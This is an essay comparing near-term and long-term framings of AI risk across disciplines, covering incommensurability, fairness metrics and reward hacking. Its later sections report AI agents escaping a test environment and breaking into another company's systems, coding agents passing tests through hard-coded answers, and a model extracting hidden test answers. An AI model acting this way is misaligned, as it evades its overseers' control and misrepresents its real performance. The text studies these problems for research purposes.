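# Near-term and long-term framings of AI risk in philosophy, computer science, law and social science

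## What near-term and long-term AI risk mean

Researchers who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by time. A common example of a near-term harm is a hiring system that scores women or Black applicants below equally qualified competitors because it learned from a company's past decisions. An auditor can identify the people harmed and compare their scores with those of other applicants. A common example of a long-term risk is a future system, more capable than its makers, that pursues a goal they did not intend and that nobody manages to switch off. Researchers can study this risk only through argument and experiments on weaker systems.

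Near-term harm is harm from AI systems that exist or are close to use, and people who use the phrase often imply that the harm is well documented. Long-term risk is possible harm from more advanced AI, or harm whose effects reach far into the future. Much of the long-term literature deals with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. These definitions are untidy because the one for long-term risk covers two different things and the one for existential risk doesn't specify a time.

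### The two research communities

AI ethics is research on the harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies come about and what they do. In 2014 the organisers of *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a workshop at the large machine-learning conference NIPS, wrote of "growing anxieties" about automated decisions in employment, health care and policing. The workshop grew into a conference, FAT* (2018), which announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and over 450 participants. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, the field's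 two main venues are this conference, now called ACM FAccT, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which also dates from 2018. Authors at these conferences typically ask whether a system for credit or parole treats groups unequally, who is accountable for a wrong decision, and how the person affected can contest it.

AI safety is research on keeping capable AI systems from causing severe harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of control. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces the modern field to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000. Academics such as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject to a wider audience. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* also traces it to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that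 seeks the causes where effort does the most good. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented these concerns as five practical engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the intended task.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the field has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it. Much of the work happens at AI companies and non-profits, and researchers post results on preprint servers and two web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. They typically ask whether a training objective captures what developers want, whether developers would notice a model concealing its behaviour, and how people can supervise a system that outperforms them.

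*Measuring the Machine* (2026) pairs each community with a time label "for the sake of convenience". It calls researchers who focus on immediate impacts the AI ethics community and those who focus on existential threats the AI safety community. Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, is sometimes treated as a third camp.

The pairing fits badly with what safety researchers publish. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that only 28 of 2,182 AI safety papers (1.3%) address catastrophic risk. When abstracts name a harm, they usually describe something current models already do, such as producing a bad output or giving way to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards). The count may miss some concern about future systems, since a researcher may study jailbreaks out of fear of what a later model could do without saying so in the abstract.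 Still, judging by its topics, AI safety research is largely about present systems.

People also disagree about how broad the field of AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine the simplest account, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An audit of the hiring system would then qualify. They find this account in tension with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk about their field.

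### Four distinctions under two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared the definitions then in circulation and found that writers switched criteria, sometimes within a single definition. Miles Brundage, in a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mostly once AI is much more advanced. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, set "immediate or imminent challenges" against longer-term concerns that are "less certain", which mixes a date with a degree of confidence. (Their own argument was that the two sets of issues are closely connected.)

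Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the researcher studies current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society fall now or much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the issue is fairly well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the researcher will study harms of any size or gives priority to very large ones.

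Each dimension is a spectrum, and they are not fully independent, because anyone who looks only for the largest harms will probably have to accept more speculation. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. On this account, certainty and extremity are better understood as motives for working on one problem rather than another.

Conflating these dimensions has led people to argue about different questions without realizing it. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect it soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it now, neither of which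 can be settled by a survey of arrival dates.

### Four cases

The table places four cases on the four dimensions. The placings are rough, and a specialist could dispute several of them.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Current | Immediate, with effects that can last decades | High | Serious for those it hits, not existential | Near-term |
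| AI-made disinformation | Current | Immediate and cumulative | High that it exists, lower on what it changes | Small to large | Near-term |
| Gradual erosion of democracy | Current or somewhat better | Years to generations | Low | Very large | Unsettled |
| Loss of control | More advanced, by most accounts | Unknown, possibly sudden | Low and contested | Up to extinction | Long-term |

Biased hiring fits the label "near-term" best, though only loosely. *Whose Safety?* describes the harms to Black communities in hiring, health and speech recognition as both documented and cumulative. Someone whom employers' software rejects at 25 may earn less for the rest of their working life and have less to leave to their children. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and they worry that the label "near-term" discourages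 people from investigating this. The strength of their concern depends on what "long-term" means. Someone who thinks in centuries or millennia would want to know how the effect could last that long, which Prunkl and Whittlestone don't explain.

Calling a risk near-term suggests that it is well documented, but there is little evidence on the effects of AI-made content, including disinformation. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, lists deepfake misinformation and related threats to democracy among the concerns of AI ethics, alongside bias and privacy, and the tools already exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence published in February 2026, describes ways in which AI-made content may degrade what people know, including subtle errors and "sycophantic" answers that repeat a user's own views. It also reports that researchers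 have little access to data on real interactions and few studies that follow users over time. A harm can therefore be present, in the sense that the technology is in use, while its size remains conjecture.

Gradual erosion of democracy does not fit neatly under either label. Suppose that over twenty years voters come to depend on chatbots for political information and officials come to depend on automated advice, until neither can check the other's claims. This would not require more advanced AI, so it is near-term if the label refers to capabilities but long-term if it refers to impacts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses a similar process, in which small losses of personal autonomy accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross some threshold, and calls it "highly speculative". Prunkl and Whittlestone focused most of their own research on this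 category, the medium- to long-term impacts of near- to medium-term AI, because they thought others had neglected it.

The erosion story also overlaps with loss of control, the case at the other end of the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is the active form, in which systems undermine the people overseeing them. In the passive form, people give control away by relying on AI for important decisions. Passive loss of control and the decay of democratic oversight could be the same events, yet Häggström places threats to democracy in AI ethics and loss of control in AI safety.

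Calling active loss of control "long-term" builds a forecast into the name. Some experts think it could plausibly end in human extinction, while others find the whole scenario implausible. Häggström points out that the most ambitious estimate of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He proposes dropping the terms "near-term" and "long-term". He says that his sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, and he observes that forecasts get shorter closer to Silicon Valley, where a sceptic might suspect enthusiasm or self-interest. His point about terminology holds even if those forecasts prove wrong, because a name for a kind of harm should not become false whenever someone revises a date.

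### Presentists and futurists

*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) applies a similar division to people rather than issues. Futurists think attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI, while presentists think it should go to existing and near-term AI. Baum traces futurism to the field's early days, when I. J. Good warned in 1965 of self-improving machines that would leave human intelligence far behind. Presentism began when the early predictions failed and most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one thing. The dispute revived in the 2010s as deep learning began to work and Bostrom published *Superintelligence* (2014). By 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, was calling talk of an existential threat a distraction from sexism and racism in systems already in use.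 The 2023 open letters on AI risk provoked many more such complaints.

Futurists and presentists reason in opposite directions. Many futurists start from an ethical position: if all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be vastly more of them. Philosophers now call this position longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. These futurists then look for whatever could change humanity's long-run course, and some arrive at AI. In deciding what deserves attention, this group weighs advanced AI against nuclear war and global warming much more than against biased software. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that if the leading arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, the case looks relatively stronger for spending on poverty, global health and climate change, and for attending to AI's immediate harms. Presentists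 start from existing AI, and those interested in society ask how AI affects it. Baum notes the irony that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias also leads some futurists to pass over racial bias.

Baum also distinguishes intellectualists, who think AI should be developed for its own sake as an achievement of science, from societalists, who think it should be developed for its impacts on society. Presentists and futurists can hold either view. A futurist may want to build a machine with general intelligence because that has long been the field's grand ambition, with little thought for who benefits. A presentist may refine narrow systems because such work earns publications, and may avoid speculation about the future because it looks unscientific. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, made a presentist remark that had nothing to do with discrimination or justice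 when he compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. "Presentist" is therefore not another word for AI ethics. Most people in both AI ethics and AI safety are societalists, and Baum hoped that they would regroup on that basis.

He based the scheme on reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, and he calls the factions a generalisation, since some experts accept both claims. The scheme is a useful map of motives, but he did not measure how many people hold each position.

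### When long-term concerns happen now

Baum reported that AI researchers tended to regard long-term AI as speculative and untestable, and so outside normal science. That view has been harder to maintain since 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Russell told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

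Whether he is right depends partly on the definition. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, some existing definitions implicitly include failures of current systems, while others implicitly require highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described situations in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July break-in arguably meets that description, but not the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because people regained control within days or weeks and could bear the losses.

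OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asked how far such incidents support the stronger claim that increasingly capable systems may become difficult to control. They lend it some support, because agents that evade restrictions and coordinate without permission are now a documented problem of existing technology. In terms of capabilities and certainty, this concern is therefore now mostly near-term. The extreme outcome, in which nobody can regain control, is still disputed, and some of the dispute now concerns very short periods. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reported that Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards.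 His forecast could be badly wrong, but its timescale is near-term.

### Communities and disciplines

Neither AI ethics nor AI safety is an academic discipline with its own training and standards of proof. In AI ethics, the FAT* conference drew its first papers from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. Its two keynote speakers were a professor of government and technology and a professor of law, and one of its prize papers analysed the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in classification mathematically. AI safety grew from philosophical argument about superintelligence, and machine-learning engineers, who spend their days running experiments on models, were recruited later. Prunkl and Whittlestone list philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology, law, economics and international relations among the disciplines involved in research on AI and society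 as a whole.

This mixture makes it hard to know where a disagreement comes from. A statistician and a lawyer may both work in AI ethics and still disagree over whether uneven hiring scores are a harm, because the statistician looks for a difference in error rates and the lawyer looks for a breach of someone's rights. A philosopher and an engineer in AI safety may disagree just as much over whether an argument about machines that do not yet exist counts as evidence. Some apparent disagreements between the two communities may therefore be disagreements between disciplines, and distinguishing them requires examining each discipline separately.

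## What it would mean for two framings to be incommensurable

A framing is a way of describing a problem that selects what counts as the harm, its cause, the evidence and the remedy. When a lawyer and a statistician disagree about a hiring system, more facts might settle the disagreement, or their framings might have no common measure, in which case no fact would settle it. Philosophers call such framings incommensurable, a word they use both for theories whose terms or standards don't match and for values that share no scale.

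The word "incommensurable" comes from geometry. Suppose some unit fitted exactly *n* times into the side of a square and *m* times into its diagonal. Take the largest such unit, so that *m* and *n* have no common factor. Pythagoras' theorem gives *m*² = 2*n*², so *m*² is even. Then *m* is even too, and we can write it as 2*k*. That gives *n*² = 2*k*², so *n* is also even, which contradicts the assumption that *m* and *n* have no common factor. So no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both lengths.

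Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts the legend that the gods, or perhaps his fellow Pythagoreans, drowned Hippasus of Metapontum for revealing that the side and diagonal of a square have no common unit. She adds that both lengths fit on a single scale once mathematicians allow real numbers. Even without a common unit, the two lengths can be compared, since the diagonal is longer than the side.

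### Theories on either side of a revolution

In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend applied the word "incommensurable" to scientific theories. Kuhn claimed that scientists on opposite sides of a scientific revolution partly talk past each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* separates three aspects of his claim.

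First, shared words change their meaning when one theory replaces another. "Planet" included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus'. Standards of good work change too. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because it did not explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes required of any mechanics. Once Newton's theory had won, physicists dismissed the question as illegitimate, until general relativity answered it. Finally, observers notice different things. Where a Newtonian saw a pendulum, an Aristotelian saw an object whose fall was restrained. Kuhn wrote that supporters of rival paradigms "practice their trades in different worlds", and admitted that he could not explain this any further.

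Feyerabend defined incommensurability more narrowly, applying it only to the concepts of very general theories. To an Aristotelian, "the ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place, while to a Newtonian it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre. Because the words mean different things, a prediction from one theory cannot logically contradict a prediction from the other, even when the sentences look like opposites.

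Kuhn and Feyerabend both repeatedly said that incommensurable theories can be compared, though many readers took them to be saying the opposite. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers each predict where the planets will appear, and anyone can check whose predictions are more accurate. Feyerabend's example was Brownian motion, the random jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. Scientists had known of it for decades, but it became evidence against the older thermodynamics only after Einstein explained it with the rival theory that matter consists of moving molecules. Kuhn did deny that comparison follows a fixed rule. Two scientists can both care about accuracy, simplicity and scope but weigh them differently, and so rationally prefer different theories.

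Two framings can use the same word differently without being incommensurable. Statisticians use "bias" to mean systematic error, so they would call a hiring model unbiased if it perfectly reproduced a company's past decisions, while a lawyer would call the same model biased if those decisions disadvantaged women. This causes confusion, but each can learn the other's meaning and keep their own. Ptolemy could not have added the Copernican meaning of "planet" to his theory in the same way, because his theory counted the sun as a planet and the earth as not one, and Copernicus's did the reverse.

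### From successive theories to neighbouring disciplines

Looking back after twenty years, Kuhn described incommensurability in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* as a term for the relationship between "successive scientific theories". Computer science, philosophy, law and social science exist side by side rather than succeeding one another, and law is not a science in his sense. Applying his idea to them therefore needs a defence.

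Kuhn's later work partly supports the idea that disciplines existing at the same time can be incommensurable. By the 1990s he was comparing scientific revolutions to the formation of species, with one discipline branching into several that coexist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought these branches could also be incommensurable, since their members train differently and learn to sort the same objects into conflicting kinds. But he had in mind branches of a common scientific discipline. Law and computer science have no such shared origin, so his argument does not automatically apply to them.

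Harel (2026), in *Productivity of interdisciplinary research as a challenge to Kuhn's account of incommensurability*, discusses Politi's objection that disciplines cannot be incommensurable because they don't compete. On this view, their research is "just about different things", so a physicist and an economist have nothing to disagree about. Harel replies that competition isn't necessary, because long training gives each group its own problems, concepts and ways of seeing, which make an outsider a layperson whether or not they are also a rival.

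Politi's objection is much weaker for AI harm, because the disciplines often study the same thing. An engineer, a lawyer and a sociologist may all examine one hiring system, use the words "harm" and "risk", and advise the same legislature about it. It makes sense to ask whether their framings are incommensurable when their subjects overlap like this, but a group studying contract law and a group studying how neural networks store information are probably just working on different problems.

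### Values without a common scale

Two people can understand each other, agree on every fact, and still be unable to say how much privacy is worth how much safety. Chang treats this problem about values as separate from the incommensurability of theories. She defines two values as incommensurable when no cardinal scale measures both. A cardinal scale has units, like the degrees on a thermometer, so it can express how much more of something one item has than another.

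Items that lack a common scale aren't necessarily incomparable, meaning impossible to rank. A city council might judge that preventing a wrongful arrest matters more than shortening a queue, even if it has no unit for expressing the difference. Chang adds that a comparison must always be made in some respect. Two careers may be incomparable in terms of well-being, even though one clearly offers more financial security. Likewise, the question "Which is worse, discrimination or extinction risk?" is incomplete until someone specifies whether it is about deaths, injustice, or what a particular regulator should do next year.

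Incompatibility is also distinct from incommensurability. Values are incompatible when people cannot fully realise both, as with justice and mercy towards the same criminal. A company that spends its whole safety budget on audits cannot spend the same money on research, even if a perfect scale exists for comparing the two. Many complaints that one kind of AI harm crowds out another are about incompatible uses of money or attention, which can arise whether or not the harms share a measure.

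Some philosophers also use "incommensurable" for trumping, where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Someone who holds that preventing extinction outranks preventing any amount of discrimination is making a very confident comparison. So is someone who holds that no reduction in future risk could justify violating a person's rights today.

### Two safety budgets

The best-known argument that some options cannot be ranked in the ordinary way begins with a choice between careers. Joseph Raz imagined a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and for whom neither career seemed better. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, developed this reasoning and called it the small-improvement argument.

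Suppose that an AI company has $10 million to spend on safety. It could pay outside auditors to find and correct hiring and lending models that treat groups unequally (budget A), or it could pay for experiments on whether future models would hide their behaviour from developers (budget B). The board wants whichever does more to protect people from the company's AI, but after long discussion the members cannot call either budget better. The auditors then offer to check one extra model for free, which makes A slightly better (A+). The board still finds the choice just as hard, although A+ would beat B if A and B had been equally good.

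The argument runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would be better than B, which contradicts step 3. So A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

If this is right, the budgets also lack a common cardinal scale, because such a scale would give each budget a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

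One reply is that one of the budgets is better, or they are equal, but nobody can tell which. This reply is unusually strong for AI because nobody knows how likely the experiments are to prevent a disaster. With that much uncertainty, one free audit would not change anyone's mind even if there were a perfect scale for comparing the budgets. The example can therefore show something about values only if it stipulates the facts, for example that budget A spares 400 people an unfair rejection and budget B lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. Some people will still find the choice unsettled. An expected value calculation, which multiplies each outcome's value by its probability and adds up the results, would settle it only for people who already accept a common unit of value.

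Other critics appeal to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs, and "better" may have similar borderline cases. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the small-improvement argument fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, in which case the board cannot assert steps 1 and 3 as plain truths. However, he rejects the main premise of John Broome's better-known argument for treating incomparability as vagueness.

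Chang accepts the argument but denies that it proves the options incomparable. She thinks they may instead stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". She argues from a chain of small changes. Budget B could have worse and worse versions, each with slightly fewer experiments than the last, down to one that pays for a single afternoon's work. Budget A is clearly better than that last version, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it implausible that one small step back up the chain could make comparison impossible. If no step can, then A is comparable with every version, including the original B. Several philosophers dispute this, but the example shows that people who cannot rank two closely matched budgets may have no trouble ranking a good one against a feeble one, which the small-improvement argument can obscure.

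The choice between these accounts affects what the board may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* contrasts a rule that permits any option unless another is better with a stricter rule that permits only an option at least as good as every other. The permissive rule lets the board pick either budget, while the stricter one leaves it with no justified choice. But under the permissive rule, a board that reconsiders every year could trade A for a slightly worse version of B, then trade that for a slightly worse version of A, and end up worse off than it began even though the rule permits each trade. One response is that the board should commit to a budget once it has chosen, since audits and experiments both need years of steady work.

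### Can people learn the other framing?

*On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson 1974) is the most influential attack on incommensurability in Kuhn's sense. Davidson was answering relativists who said that different groups see the world from different points of view. He argued that points of view make sense only on "a common coordinate system", and that if there is one, the groups are not so far apart. He noted that Kuhn himself explains pre-revolutionary science brilliantly in modern English.

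Davidson first considered complete failure of translation, in which no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other. He argued that to recognise that someone is speaking, we have to attribute many detailed beliefs and intentions to them, and we can hardly do that without translating some of what they say. So evidence that a language was wholly untranslatable would also be evidence that it wasn't a language. This seems right, and it rules out any claim that people in AI ethics and AI safety cannot understand each other at all. One sentence of ordinary English is enough to explain reward hacking to a lawyer. But partial failure, in which some claims can be translated and others can't, is enough to cause a serious problem between disciplines. Davidson examined partial failure too, though more briefly, and his argument against complete failure does not rule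 it out.

Kuhn eventually defended a partial version like this. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) examines his metaphor from the late 1960s and 1970s, in which scientists divided by a revolution come to see each other as separate language communities and work to become translators. He later decided that translation was the wrong model. People have to learn the other language as a child would and keep the two apart, because the conflicting terms will not fit into one vocabulary. He also insisted that the conflict is local, affecting only a few connected terms. On this view, individuals can work across the divide if they make the effort to learn both languages. A computer scientist who spends two years among lawyers can follow arguments in both fields, though she may be unable to restate every legal claim for her old colleagues.

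### What interdisciplinary research proves

Harel argues that scientific traditions are not incommensurable in Kuhn's original sense. If they were, he says, research combining them would be extremely unproductive, and it is not.

His evidence for the second premise comes from studies of publications. Larivière and colleagues counted 9.2 million interdisciplinary papers between 2000 and 2012 and found that 41.2% of all papers cited work from at least five subdisciplines. Papers that cited more subdisciplines tended to attract more citations. Leahey found a penalty on only one of three measures of interdisciplinarity. On that measure, interdisciplinary researchers published 9.6% fewer papers over a career but gained 6.2% in citations.

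These figures make it hard to believe that collaboration is nearly impossible. They are weaker evidence of integration, which research needs in order to be interdisciplinary by Harel's own definition. A machine-learning paper can cite a philosopher in its opening paragraph and use nothing from philosophy afterwards. Harel considers this objection and calls it desperate because citations and mixed teams are plausible signs of integration. They probably are on average, but the averages include only published work, and pairs of disciplines that cannot work together will produce few joint papers.

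The first premise is more doubtful. Harel supposes that overcoming incommensurability would take something like a second PhD. If only a few terms conflict, collaborators need to master only those terms, and they may not need to do even that. Groups can cooperate by using a shared map or form that they understand differently, which sociologists call a "boundary object". Harel's argument concerns Kuhn's 1962 account, and he concedes in a note that it might not apply to a weaker concept of incommensurability.

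He also states the thesis he attacks as a universal claim that every tradition is incommensurable with every other. Even if that claim is false, some pairs of traditions may still be incommensurable. We can learn little from thousands of successful biochemistry papers about whether a human-rights lawyer and an alignment researcher share standards of evidence. To find out, we have to compare those two directly.

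### Three tests

Two framings may lack a common measure in their language, standards of evidence, or values. This depends on whether people on each side can translate the other's claims, accept the same evidence, and rank harms on a shared scale. Two framings can have a common measure in one of these respects but not in another.

To test translation, a lawyer can restate an engineer's claim in legal terms, and the engineer can judge whether the restatement covers the same cases and has the same consequences. If defining a term fixes any mismatch, as it does with "bias", the problem was ambiguity. The test would show incommensurability if every restatement changed the cases or the consequences, and the lawyer could not adopt the engineer's term because it contradicts how legal concepts already sort those cases. In AI, "system" may be such a term. An engineer may use it to mean the model, while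 a sociologist may include the managers who bought the model and the staff who follow its output, and may deny that the model alone can succeed or fail.

The evidence test applies only once both sides agree on what a claim means and what a study found. Suppose a model conceals its behaviour in a laboratory experiment. An engineer takes this as a reason to worry about later models, and a social scientist answers that staged tests reveal little about how people use AI at work. If the social scientist can name a result that would change her mind, such as the same behaviour in records of ordinary use, the two share a standard and disagree about how strong the evidence is. They fail the test if one side rejects a whole type of evidence that the other relies on and neither can defend its rule about what counts as evidence by appealing to anything the other accepts.

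One way to test whether the harms can be ranked is to stipulate the facts and the respect in which the harms are to be compared, then offer people a choice like the one between the two budgets. Ranking fails if people who understand both framings, and whose judgements are not merely vague, find neither option better, and still find neither better after one is slightly improved. That would show that the harms have no common scale. Two people choosing differently would not show this, because they may accept the same scale and disagree about how many unfair rejections are as bad as a given risk of catastrophe. Showing the stronger claim that the harms are incomparable would require one option to get drastically worse without anyone being able to say that it had become the worse of the two.

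## How computer science frames AI harm

Computer scientists usually study a harm by defining it as a failure they can measure. They decide what counts as part of the system, specify what it should do, and count how often its outputs depart from the specification. The specification for a hiring model might require that equally qualified men and women face the same chance of rejection. The specification for a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, might require that the finished program does what the customer asked. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, connect this approach to abstraction, which students learn on the first day of a computer science course. Abstraction means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else.

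Researchers in both AI ethics and AI safety work this way. Roytburg and Miller contrast safety researchers, who often blame failures on a badly specified objective, with ethics researchers, who blame social and technical systems that reproduce old inequalities. The contrast fits much of AI ethics, but not the many fairness papers by computer scientists.

### Fairness as a comparison of error rates

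Some US courts use COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Reporters at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how they fit together. Her argument needs three quantities:

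- **False positive rate (FPR):** of the people who do not reoffend, the share with a high-risk label.
- **False negative rate (FNR):** of the people who do reoffend, the share with a low-risk label.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** of the people with a high-risk label, the share who do reoffend.

ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe compared PPVs. The quantities depend on each other through the base rate *p*, the share of a group who reoffend. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

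FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups have different base rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correct high-risk labels | 350 | 210 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
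| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

People labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A than in group B.

A better algorithm would make fewer mistakes in both groups, but the conflict would remain. If PPV rose to 0.9 and FNR fell to 0.1, the false positive rate would drop to 10% in group A and 4.3% in group B, and group A's rate would still be 2.3 times group B's. That ratio depends only on the base rates as long as PPV and FNR are equal across the groups. The designers could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 20% and keep the FNR at 30%, but then 78% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend, against 60% in group B. The conflict disappears only when the base rates match or the tool makes no false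 positives. The identity is arithmetic about errors, so it applies equally to a judge working from intuition.

Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If PPVs and false negative rates were equal for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The gap ProPublica found was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The base rates themselves may be inaccurate. If police catch a larger share of Black defendants who reoffend, official records will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

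She also calculated how unequal error rates could affect prison sentences. If a court gives everyone with a low-risk label one year in prison and everyone with a high-risk label three, the average sentences of the two groups' non-reoffenders differ by two years multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example above, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve about four months longer on average than those in group B.

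None of this determines which measure a court should equalise. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Selbst and colleagues say the choice depends on the setting. In a résumé screen, a false negative ends a good candidate's chances, while a false positive means an extra interview for the employer. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. ProPublica and Northpointe could understand each other's claims and accepted the same data, so their dispute didn't come from a failure of translation or a disagreement about evidence. Their criteria were incompatible, but the identity doesn't settle whether the two kinds of unfairness can be measured on the same scale.

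### When the objective is wrong

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines an accident as a case where designers had a goal in mind but the system they built produced harmful and unexpected results. It classifies accidents by whether the designers wrote the wrong objective, knew the right one but could not practically check it often, or specified the right one for a system that then learned badly from poor data.

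A misspecified objective rewards something other than what its designers want. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an office. If it earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way, because the objective gives the vase no value. If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can close its eyes, which is an example of reward hacking. One common cause is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. The amount of bleach a robot uses may track how much it cleans, but if the designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

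Amodei and colleagues wrote that people can discuss AI accidents without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They listed fairness as a separate concern, although a biased hiring model fits their description of a wrong objective quite well, because the company wanted good employees but the model learned to match the choices of its past managers.

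Reward hacking is now a practical problem for companies that use coding agents, because developers cannot read all the code the agents write and so rely on automated tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. The researchers held back other tests that combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests tried joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test might do both in one query. The researchers measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

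Every model tested could pass almost all the visible tests. One agent's "compiler", which should have translated source code into machine instructions, was really a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on jobs of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on jobs of over 25,000. However, code size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the larger gaps.

Some of the gap is probably ordinary failure. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns against counting every program that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones as a hack. Its monitor checks for more direct signs of hacking, such as values copied from the visible tests or answers written straight into the code. In SpecBench, weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect if many of them were trying to build the whole program and failing.

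Models can also uncover hidden tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model exploited the test environment to reveal information about hidden tests, and in one it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on what it counted as success: 11.3 hours if it scored such attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it scored them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

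### What a clean test record proves

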